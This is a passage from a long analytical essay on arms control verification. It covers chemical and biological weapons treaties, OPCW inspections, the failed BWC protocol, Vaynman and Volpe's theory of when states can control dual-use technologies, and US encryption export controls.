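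The Soviet Union joined the convention and expanded its weapons programme at about the same time. From around 1973 much of the work went through Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued for years about whether to believe them. The head of one Biopreparat institute defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted to the programme, which had violated the convention.

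Soviet officials would probably have obstructed inspectors in the 1970s, as they and their Russian successors did in the 1990s. American and British teams visited some Soviet and Russian sites between 1991 and 1994, but their hosts kept them out of the areas that mattered most, and the arrangement had collapsed by 1996. Still, repeated refusals in the 1970s would have given other governments reason for suspicion well before 1989.

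### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The chemical treaty took two decades to negotiate. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to run it. Earlier arms control had barely affected private companies, but this treaty would open tens of thousands of chemical plants to possible inspection.

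Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not develop, make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. As in the biological convention, what counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that use. This rule, known as the general-purpose criterion, covers even chemicals that nobody has invented yet, but it is hard to enforce because inspectors cannot directly observe what a chemical is intended for.

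**The lists.** To give inspectors something they can check, the convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three "schedules", and adds a catch-all category for large plants making other organic chemicals. The rules loosen as commercial use increases. The Office of Technology Assessment set out the main thresholds:

| Category | Commercial use | Yearly output that triggers a declaration | Notice of a routine inspection |
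|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | 100 grams | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2 | Low to moderate | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | High | 30 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | High | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some types | 120 hours |

The schedules determine what companies report, but the treaty's ban also covers chemicals that are not on any of them. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used an unlisted nerve agent. The general-purpose criterion already made it illegal, and members added that family of agents to Schedule 1 the following year.

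**Declarations.** Each government needs a domestic law to bind its companies and an office to collect their reports. Britain's office deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). British law requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to hand over information and admit inspectors. Anyone who wants to make, keep or use a Schedule 1 chemical generally also needs a licence. In 2025, 11 organisations received one for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes. Britain may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total. Most reporting concerns more ordinary business. In 2025, 66 organisations declared large-scale production of unlisted organic chemicals, nine made full declarations for Schedule 2 chemicals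 and none did for Schedule 3.

For routine inspections, the OPCW chooses sites from the declarations and sends a team to check that each plant is doing what its owner reported. It can inspect most industrial sites no more than twice a year, and inspections of plants making Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals last up to 24 hours. Britain received five inspections in 2025. Three were at industrial plants, and the team took samples for analysis at one of them. The other two were at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory.

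The OPCW carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries between 1997 and August 2025, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025). That is about 170 a year, far fewer than the IAEA carries out, and the United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants in the early 1990s. Most plants will never be inspected, so the system relies heavily on the chance of an inspection to deter cheating.

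A member that seriously suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere on the other's territory. The accused government cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. On paper, this is a stronger power than the IAEA has.

No OPCW member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requested one and found nothing would look foolish and might face a challenge in return. It might also have to reveal how it came by its suspicions. The OPCW runs practice challenge inspections, but nobody knows how well a real one would work against a government determined to obstruct it.

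Chemical companies worried that foreign inspectors would learn how their processes worked. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits how long inspectors can stay and allows governments to agree in advance what inspectors may see at a particular plant. Under "managed access", a company may cover sensitive equipment or keep inspectors out of a room, but the government must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions some other way. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that inspections might add only marginally to the risk of industrial espionage, because spies had many easier methods.

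### Stockpiles destroyed, and violations since

By August 2025 members had destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they had declared. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Fourteen countries had declared a total of 97 weapons factories, and by 2025 they had demolished 74 and converted 23 to peaceful work. The nuclear treaty has led to no comparable disarmament, but armies had also come to value chemical weapons much less than nuclear ones, which must have made chemical weapons easier to give up.

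The phrase "all declared weapons" leaves out a lot. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention, and Japan has still not cleared the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. According to the Chinese delegation, as reported in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), Japan has missed four deadlines and may miss the next one, in 2027.

Syria is the worst known violator among the members. It joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a nerve-agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. The OPCW verified the destruction of everything Syria declared but could never confirm that the declaration was complete. The government of Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons, and the OPCW identified the Syrian armed forces as responsible for several of the attacks.

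The consequences were modest. Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN-OPCW investigation in 2017, and OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Inspectors could not look properly until Assad fell in December 2024. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that his government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warns that the United States has since halted its funding for finding and destroying such weapons.

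Britain blames Russian military intelligence for the Salisbury attack, which targeted a former Russian spy and led to the death of a local woman. Western governments also blame Russia for poisoning the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a similar agent in 2020. Russia denies both. In October 2025, the OPCW's director-general told its Executive Council that growing numbers of allegations worldwide were "of great concern" (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). The organisation's staff cannot open an investigation unless a member asks for one.

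None of these cases involved a declared commercial plant secretly making weapons for its government. Perhaps routine inspections work, or perhaps a government that wants chemical weapons makes them at a site it has not declared. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and routine inspections do nothing about undeclared sites.

### Why the chemical companies supported inspection

The American chemical industry fought the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s but helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1980s. Much of the change came from the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange persuaded manufacturers that military work could ruin their reputation. By 1990 Occidental Chemical was refusing to sell the Army an ingredient for a new generation of chemical weapons.

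In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 percent of American production capacity, began supporting a treaty banning chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons. The members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They expected to do better by helping shape the treaty than by leaving it to diplomats. Opposing a ban on poison gas would also have looked terrible.

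Industry experts then met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva and helped to draft the inspection procedures. In 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts proposed wider inspections than governments eventually accepted. The early drafts concentrated on plants making dual-use chemicals, which were mostly in Western countries. The companies wanted random inspections of any plant capable of making weapons or their ingredients, which would spread the burden to their competitors and make cheating harder. The American government liked the idea at first, but helped to narrow it after realising that it would open some sensitive military sites to routine inspection.

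The companies also had money at stake, because the convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*, a reprint of a White House fact sheet from the 1997 ratification campaign, estimates that $500 million to $600 million a year in two-way trade was at risk. The expected burden was small by comparison. The White House expected the treaty to cover fewer than 2,000 American companies, over 90 percent of which would only fill in a two-page form each year, and about 140 of which would face routine inspections. These figures come from an advocate of ratification, but the industry had tested the inspection procedures in seven trial inspections and was satisfied with them.

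The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. A few weeks earlier, the head of the manufacturers' association said that senators always seemed surprised that the chemical industry supported it, according to another release from the Federation of American Scientists. The industry still supports the convention, but in 2023 its global trade body, the International Council of Chemical Associations, objected to "too many repeated inspections" at plants with good records. It wanted more inspections in countries that had gone a long time without one (ICCA, 2023).

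### Why the drug companies resisted it

The main American drug and biotechnology associations also supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they accepted arms control inspections in principle but objected to similar ones in their own plants.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began exchanging information voluntarily in 1987, but this did little to settle suspicions. In 1995 they started negotiating a protocol that would add inspections. The negotiations were slow. By 1998 the number of disputed passages was growing as fast as the text, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the BWC*.

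The draft's main elements were yearly declarations of plants that could make biological weapons, investigations when one member accused another, and visits that needed no accusation, to check or clarify the declarations. The American drug industry accepted the declarations and the investigations in principle. But it wanted investigations to go ahead only with a three-quarters vote in favor, whereas the chemical treaty requires a three-quarters vote to stop one. It rejected the visits, which the associations' leaders called "low-threshold challenge inspections".

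The companies gave several reasons. A drug company's most valuable property may be a single strain of bacteria that fits in a small vial, and it could lose years of work if one sample were stolen. The layout of a production line can also be a trade secret. Gillian Woollett, who spoke for the main drug industry association, told the trade reporter Seachrist that a bad protocol could also ruin a company's reputation by linking it to biological weapons. A chemical company once associated with napalm could improve its image by admitting inspectors, whereas a vaccine maker had more to lose just from being on the list.

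They also doubted that the visits would catch anyone. The case is clearest in Brown (2021), in *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, a set of slides by an official at the U.S. Commerce Department. Nuclear and chemical inspectors count critical materials, but a bacterium such as *E. coli* weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can copy itself every 15 minutes. At that rate a single cell would need only 40 doublings, or ten hours, to become about a gram:

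$$2^{40} \times 10^{-12}\ \text{g} \approx 1.1\ \text{g}$$

Cultures are limited by food and space, but a company can still grow a large stock from almost nothing, or destroy one before inspectors arrive. Inspectors therefore learn very little from the amount in the freezer on the day they visit.

Brown also describes a trial visit to an American government facility. The visitors learned some proprietary information and became more suspicious of the areas they could not enter. The organisers concluded that it was "almost impossible to demonstrate" that no weapons work was taking place or ever would. But this is a demanding standard, which IAEA inspectors could not meet either. The trial is also fairly weak evidence, because it was a single exercise run by a government that was already sceptical.

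Supporters of the protocol replied that health regulators already inspected drug factories closely, so a few more visitors would add little burden. Klotz and colleagues, a group of arms control scientists and drug industry staff, agreed that most fears about trade secrets were manageable if American law let a plant's own managers decide what visitors could see. The two sides still disagreed about visits that were not prompted by an accusation. Some industry scientists were more willing to accept inspections than their trade associations were. After the protocol failed, over a dozen senior industry scientists designed trial inspections for CSIS, a Washington research institute.

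The industries' different histories with arms control may have mattered as much as biology. The chemical industry had almost 20 years to get used to its treaty, while one of the drug industry's first experiences of arms control was a Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994. The State Department arranged the visit under the same exchange that let Western teams into Russian sites, but handled it badly, and the drug companies were warier of inspectors afterward.

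### The collapse of 2001 and the talks since

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other members that the United States would not accept the protocol, even with changes. The Bush administration argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put commercial secrets and national security at risk. The talks broke down because few governments saw much point in a system without the country that had the largest biotechnology industry.

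The drug companies helped to defeat the protocol, but the administration probably would have rejected it anyway. The companies' demands for managed access and fewer visits helped to weaken the draft, and critics then used its weakness as a reason to reject it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued that rogue states would hide their weapons work behind the confidentiality rules the companies wanted. The Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency had their own reasons to oppose the protocol, because inspectors might have exposed secret American research on defence against biological weapons. Companies can be expected to lobby against regulation, and it was the administration that decided how much weight to give them.

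The convention still has no inspectors in late 2026. After their 2022 review conference, members set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention in seven areas, including compliance and verification. The group's August 2026 session made some progress on a body to review new science, but members remained divided over controls on transfers of materials and technology, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The group then had five days of negotiation left before it had to report to the next review conference, in 2027. As its December session opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports. Even if the group's report succeeds,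 it can only recommend measures, which members would then have to agree on.

### What a ban on states leaves open

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on subway trains in Tokyo, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. They had killed seven people with it in the city of Matsumoto the year before. Aum had recruited trained chemists and bought supplies through companies it controlled, without help from any government.

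Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was not yet in force, but had no law against making sarin. Its parliament passed one within weeks of Aum's attack. Inspections under the convention would probably not have stopped the attack, because inspectors go to the plants that companies declare and Aum would not have declared its own. Police or suppliers had a better chance of noticing the sarin production.

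The attack partly supports Joy's fear of mass harm by small groups. But at least in 1995, knowledge alone was not enough. Aum was rich and built a dedicated chemical plant, yet it made an impure product and spread it crudely, and its attempts at biological weapons failed altogether. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 study, thought chemical weapons were probably more accessible to such groups than biological ones.

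Governments have since tried to close the gap with domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to pass such laws, and Security Council Resolution 1540 extended the requirement to every state. The OPCW (2026) still works from the principle that fully implementing the convention in itself helps counter terrorism, but many countries have not fully implemented it. Of the 24 states in the UN talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, 14 have comprehensive laws on chemical weapons, five have partial ones and five have none.

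Control also depends on suppliers. In late 2026 the OPCW published guidelines to help chemical companies check who their customers are and spot suspicious orders, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026). A company can ignore the guidelines unless its own government makes such checks compulsory. Companies that sell synthetic DNA face a similar problem when they screen orders.

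Customer checks would not have prevented the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in autumn 2001, a few months after the protocol collapsed. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, who died before any trial. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had lawful access to anthrax through a government defence programme that the convention allows.

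## Which features let states control a technology?

Foreign inspectors regularly visit nuclear plants and chemical factories, but the Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for routine inspections of drug factories. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) trace such differences to how a technology's military and civilian uses overlap. Nearly every technology has both kinds of use, so they think the label "dual-use" explains little on its own.

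Their theory starts from a dilemma about inspection. A government that signs an arms control treaty wants to see enough of its rival's activities to catch cheating, but wants to reveal as little as possible about everything else it has. If the least inspection that would catch cheating exposes more than either side can tolerate, they cannot make a deal, even if both would be safer without the weapon.

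### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it on four points:

- **Appearance.** A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship has, whereas a microbe looks the same whoever grows it.
- **Development.** Military and civilian versions may need the same equipment and production methods, or quite different ones.
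- **Deployment.** Armed forces may keep the technology in distinctive places, such as missile silos.
- **Conversion.** If it takes a long time to turn the civilian version into a weapon, other governments have time to notice.

Low distinguishability means that states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to catch a violation.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. High integration makes inspection more dangerous for the host country. Suppose two countries ban armed drones and inspect each other's civilian drone factories. The inspectors might learn how their host would build other military drones in a war, which factories to bomb first, and how its commercial power systems work. Inspectors at a uranium plant would learn less about the host's other military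 and commercial technology.

The two features give four combinations. The last two columns count the historical cases in each and how many of them led to an agreement of some kind:

| Telling military from civilian use | Range of uses | Prediction | Cases | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Narrow | Best prospects, with many ways to check | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | Wide | Modest prospects; states rely on their own intelligence or on tightly restricted inspections | 16 | 16 |
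| Hard | Narrow | Modest prospects; intrusive inspections of a limited set of activities | 6 | 3 |
| Hard | Wide | A "dead zone" in which almost no agreement is workable | 5 | 1 |

Warships are easy to recognise but have many uses. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size and number of the great powers' warships without inspectors, who might have learned about everything else in the shipyard. Intelligence services could see what kind of ship a rival was building but were worse at judging its weight, and Italy and Japan built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit.

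When states do inspect widely used weapons, they restrict what inspectors can see. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited where inspectors could go and for how long. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed intrusive inspections, but only for a set number of years.

### The evidence from 29 cases

Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon, or to carry one, since the start of the industrial revolution. Their list has 24 technologies, from machine guns to cyber weapons, and they checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Five of the technologies changed enough over time to count as two cases each, for a total of 29 cases. For each case, they rated both features as high or low, then looked at what states had agreed to and what had worried the negotiators.

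They judge that 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, and none contradicts it. The other five are neutral, mostly because a victor imposed the limits on a defeated country or because nobody had much reason to want limits.

The evidence for distinguishability looks good. States reached some agreement in all 18 cases where the military version was easy to recognise, but in only four of the 11 where it was not. The evidence for integration is much weaker. Among those 11, states reached agreements in three of the six cases with a narrow range of uses and in one of the five with a wide range. If the four agreements were distributed at random among the 11 cases, at least three would be in the narrow group about 35 percent of the time. The counts therefore cannot establish that integration matters, and the argument depends on what negotiators said and did in particular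 cases.

Long-range rockets are one of the better cases for the idea that states can control a weapon more easily when they can tell it apart from civilian technology, because the rockets changed but the rivals were still the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1964 the two countries discussed freezing their numbers of ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for space flights and missiles. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both programs, and the Soviets refused.

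By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and it and the Soviet Union agreed on limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

Better spy satellites are one alternative explanation. Another is that the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers and had less to lose from a freeze. Vaynman and Volpe accept that both helped, but they argue that the Americans could see the launch sites well enough in 1962 and could not tell what they were for. A 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the improvement to differences in the rockets themselves, which is fairly persuasive.

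### Was nuclear technology easy to separate?

Joy's *Wired* essay described the nuclear technologies of 1945 as "reasonably separable into commercial and military uses" and said that tests and radioactivity made them easier to monitor.

Vaynman and Volpe reach nearly the opposite conclusion, rating military and civilian uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish on all four points. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. A weapons programme and a power programme follow much the same path until the last stage, and a country that has built up enough fissile material can then produce a weapon quickly. In 1963, a US intelligence estimate already described the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

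Joy's claim is trivially true of 1945, since nobody was selling nuclear power yet. But it was already a doubtful guide to the future. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal panel wanted international ownership precisely because a peaceful plant and a military one could look alike. Joy was right that a finished warhead has no civilian use and that a test is easy to detect, but by the time a country tests a bomb, it already has one. Inspectors can use radioactivity to find and measure nuclear material, but not to learn what its owner plans to do with it.

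According to Vaynman and Volpe, states accepted nuclear inspections because nuclear technology has few uses. It generates electricity, makes explosives and produces isotopes, usually at sites well away from other industry and other weapons. Even complete access to a country's reactors would reveal little about its tanks, its aircraft or the rest of its economy.

West Germany's worries during the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty fit this account. In 1967 its officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no concern about secrets outside the nuclear industry. President Johnson helped address the complaint about unfair competition by offering to place American civilian plants under inspection too. Inspections could also make a Soviet attack on West Germany less likely by reassuring Moscow that the country was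 not secretly building a bomb.

Under the theory, inspections may help an enemy target nuclear plants, but this risk is tolerable because the damage is limited to those plants. Such a risk can still be serious, and its limits probably do little to reassure Iran, whose plants two nuclear-armed states have now bombed.

If Vaynman and Volpe are right, part of Joy's argument is weak. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to be harder to inspect than nuclear technology because they "do not divide clearly" into commercial and military uses, but neither does nuclear technology, which has had inspectors for more than half a century. His observation that companies would pursue the new technologies very widely is the better reason for pessimism.

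### Why chemical and biological technology ended up in different groups

Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and post-1953 biological technology the same ratings. In both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the weapons belong to a few specialised military units while the civilian industry reaches into much of the economy. Yet they group chemical technology with nuclear technology, among those that states can inspect, and put post-1953 biological technology in the dead zone.

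One explanation for the difference between the chemical and biological weapons negotiations is whose secrets mattered more in each. Armed forces saw few risks in chemical inspections. Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets, but by the 1990s much of their technology was old and widely known, and domestic regulators already inspected their plants. Biotechnology companies, which resisted inspections, had more to lose because they were constantly making new discoveries.

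This is a plausible account of the two industries, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction. No one could have predicted from the ratings alone which technology would get inspectors. They would have had to watch the industries lobby, and by then the outcome was nearly settled. Novelty, meaning how much of an industry's knowledge is still secret, seems to explain much of the difference, and it is not one of the theory's two features.

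The dates also fit the integration argument poorly. Vaynman and Volpe begin their biological case in 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA, but they link the great expansion of civilian biotechnology to the genetic engineering techniques of 1973. Regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug only in 1982. Governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, without inspectors, in 1972, before that expansion. Drug companies already ran large fermentation plants by then, so there was some civilian industry to protect. Still, Soviet secrecy and the low military value of the weapons seem to explain the 1972 text better than integration does. Integration more convincingly explains why the inspection protocol failed in 2001.

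Before 1953, biological technology had few uses of any kind. Vaynman and Volpe count the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as strong support for their theory, although it had no inspections, which is not quite what they predict for technologies with few uses. They argue that states managed without inspections by banning only use in war, since other countries would probably notice a biological attack but might never notice a stockpile.

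### How satellites entered the dead zone

Satellites could do very little in the 1950s and 1960s. Military ones took photographs or did a few other specialised jobs, scientific ones looked and behaved differently, and hardly any company depended on either. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit but created no means of inspection. American officials thought they could detect a violation themselves. A 1966 report concluded that "it would be extremely difficult to conceal such a program".

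They also had little reason to expect cheating, because ballistic missiles could deliver a warhead more cheaply and effectively than a satellite. And they preferred not to ask for inspections of Soviet launches, in case the Soviet Union asked to inspect launches of American spy satellites.

Both features changed during the 1970s. Space stations and the planned American Space Shuttle could manoeuvre close to other spacecraft, and a vehicle that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Armed forces began to depend on satellites for navigation, communications and targeting, while companies used them for shipping and surveying. The Global Positioning System, which the Pentagon first tested in orbit in 1978, eventually used the same satellites to serve soldiers and civilians.

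By 1978 the superpowers were working on weapons to destroy each other's satellites, and the Soviet programme was ahead. That year the head of the CIA, Stansfield Turner, warned that the "Russians can kill us in space" (Bateman 2020, *America Can Protect Its Satellites Without Kinetic Space Weapons*), and President Carter opened talks on a ban. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the Shuttle to count as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans refused because they regarded it as a civilian vehicle, but they could not think of a good way to prove that it was harmless. The Americans also suspected that the Soviet Union could hide weapons on ordinary satellites.

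The talks of 1978–79 failed, as did further efforts in 1981–82 and 1987–89. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration said a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify because spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Letting Soviet inspectors examine American space systems might help, it said, but would create "an unacceptable risk" of exposing secret information and could also harm civilian uses of space.

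The evidence supports Vaynman and Volpe's explanation over the obvious alternative, that bad relations between the superpowers prevented an anti-satellite agreement. General hostility should have blocked missile treaties as well, but the two governments signed the SALT II treaty on missiles in June 1979. In 1987, while the last round of anti-satellite talks was making no progress, they agreed to an elaborate system of inspections for intermediate-range missiles. The first anti-satellite talks had also stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

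The Reagan administration may simply not have wanted a ban, and this is harder to rule out. It had announced a missile defence programme in 1983 that might use weapons in space, and in 1985 an American fighter jet destroyed a satellite with a missile. Verification problems would have been a convenient public reason for refusing a ban. The problems were real, but the documents cannot show that Reagan would have signed a treaty if they had been solved.

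Governments have shown some restraint in anti-satellite tests, which other countries can see. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium in 1983, and at the end of 1985 Congress barred American tests against objects in space. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests with missiles launched from Earth, and 155 countries supported a similar commitment at the UN General Assembly. These measures fit Vaynman and Volpe's advice for the dead zone, which is to limit what states do with a technology rather than what they own. The drawback is that nobody can respond to a violation until it has happened.

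### Other explanations for state control

The high cost of fissile material may explain nuclear control at least as well as a narrow range of uses does. Enriched uranium and plutonium gave governments something to own, license and count. Cost is the better explanation for control within a country, because Vaynman and Volpe ask when states can agree to limit one another, not how a government controls its own companies. Joy was worried about both kinds of control. But scarcity cannot explain why chemical plants have inspectors, since many of the ingredients for chemical weapons are cheap and plentiful. Cost is also only partly a rival to Vaynman and Volpe's theory, which already includes it as part of integration.

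Governments also find it easier to give up weapons they do not want. The United States expected little from biological weapons when it renounced them, and neither superpower badly needed bombs in orbit. Both did accept limits on long-range missiles, which they valued more than almost anything else they had. The pattern is fairly consistent across treaties, with states mostly banning weapons of doubtful use and putting ceilings on the ones they rely on. Military usefulness therefore seems to explain how much states give up, while distinguishability and integration explain more about how they check compliance.

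Those who emphasise superpower interest cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their main evidence, since both superpowers pressed other countries to join. Vaynman and Volpe do not deny this, but argue that the treaty also depended on a technology that countries such as West Germany could safely open to inspection. The two explanations are compatible. Without the superpowers there would probably have been no treaty, and if nuclear plants had been full of unrelated military secrets, the treaty might have looked more like the Biological Weapons Convention.

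Wartime origin, which is close to Joy's own explanation, is a poor predictor of state control beyond the atomic bomb. Radar and the long-range rocket also came out of military programmes in the Second World War, but companies now sell radar sets and rocket launches. Poison gas came from the commercial dye industry and was eventually banned completely. The war probably mattered to nuclear technology because it left the American government owning the plants before any company had a nuclear product to sell. When Congress created a state monopoly in 1946, there was no established industry to oppose it.

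### The theory's limits

With only 29 cases and two possible ratings for each feature, a few different judgements could change the findings. Vaynman and Volpe rated the technologies and also decided whether each outcome fitted the theory. Some of these decisions look generous. The failed missile freeze of 1964 and the successful nuclear treaty both count as strong support, because the two technologies belong to a group with "modest prospects", a prediction vague enough to fit either result.

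The study also counts motor vehicles as strong support, because they are in the dead zone and no agreement limits them. But its summary of results lists no failed talks on motor vehicles, as it does for anti-satellite weapons, and it is not obvious that states ever wanted to limit them. The study counts early firearms, which also had no agreement, as neutral for roughly this reason.

An agreement counts even if it later collapses, because the features of a technology can make a treaty possible but do not keep governments in it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range missiles, expired in February 2026, even though the missiles were as easy to recognise as ever.

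The study covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, which is its most important limit for commercial technologies. Vaynman and Volpe exclude components such as semiconductors, enabling technologies such as electricity, support technologies such as communications and cryptology, and means of production, in which they include high-performance computers. They say that most of these would fall in the dead zone and that no international agreements limit them, so including them would overstate the support for the theory. States had little to gain from limiting engines or vacuum pumps in the first place.

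This is a fair reason for leaving them out, but the claim about agreements is too strong. The study counts export control arrangements, in which supplier countries agree to restrict sales of certain items, as agreements on early drones. One of these is the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, whose control list also covers advanced computers, chipmaking equipment and encryption. By the same standard, states have agreed to limit several of the excluded technologies, even though these are widely used and their military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology, so their forecast for it goes beyond the cases they tested.

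### How American controls on encryption gave way

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were governments, and American law treated it as a munition. Companies needed a licence from the State Department to export encryption products, and the department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreakers. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States.

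The government's lead in knowledge disappeared first. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others could hear. British government mathematicians had found the main ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret, but the secrecy delayed academic researchers very little.

Demand for encryption came later, with personal computers and the internet. Banks and online shops needed it, and software companies wanted to sell one product worldwide. From 1992 these companies could get quick approval to export products with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about a trillion possibilities. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version at home and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days,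 using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. The same machines would have needed 65,536 times as long for a 56-bit key:

$$2^{56-40} \times 8\ \text{days} = 524{,}288\ \text{days} \approx 1{,}400\ \text{years}$$

Even a 56-bit key gave only brief protection. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in under three days.

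In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which was meant to allow strong encryption while preserving the government's own access. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, and two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key for decrypting them. Companies and civil liberties groups opposed the idea, few customers bought the devices, and foreign buyers had no reason to want a product that the US government could unlock.

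The US government also failed to stop the spread of free encryption software. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters also published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version into a computer.

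In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies argued that US export controls were giving their market to foreign competitors without keeping encryption from anyone. That year, a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing rules for source code violated free speech, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

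In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules. In January 2000 the government let companies export products with keys of any length to most customers abroad after a single technical review. It kept some controls, including bans on sales to countries under embargo.

Encryption would almost certainly fall in the dead zone if the study included it, because a bank and an army can use the same mathematics, and nearly every computer now depends on it. The government's main difficulty, more than inspection, was that anyone could copy the software at almost no cost and foreign programmers could write their own. Companies had also pressed for looser nuclear rules in the 1950s, but Congress could let them have reactors and still keep track of the uranium, whereas encryption software gave officials nothing comparable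 to track.

The controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products by several years, which had some value to the NSA. They also did lasting damage to security, because many websites kept supporting the weak export versions long after the law had changed. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using this weaker encryption.

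## Should weapons-style limits be extended to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics?

Most of those who responded to Joy accepted at least some of the dangers but objected to his remedy, relinquishment. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, wrote that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy's forecasts against sceptics. Several critics were willing to give up some research, so much of the dispute is about how much to give up and who would enforce it.

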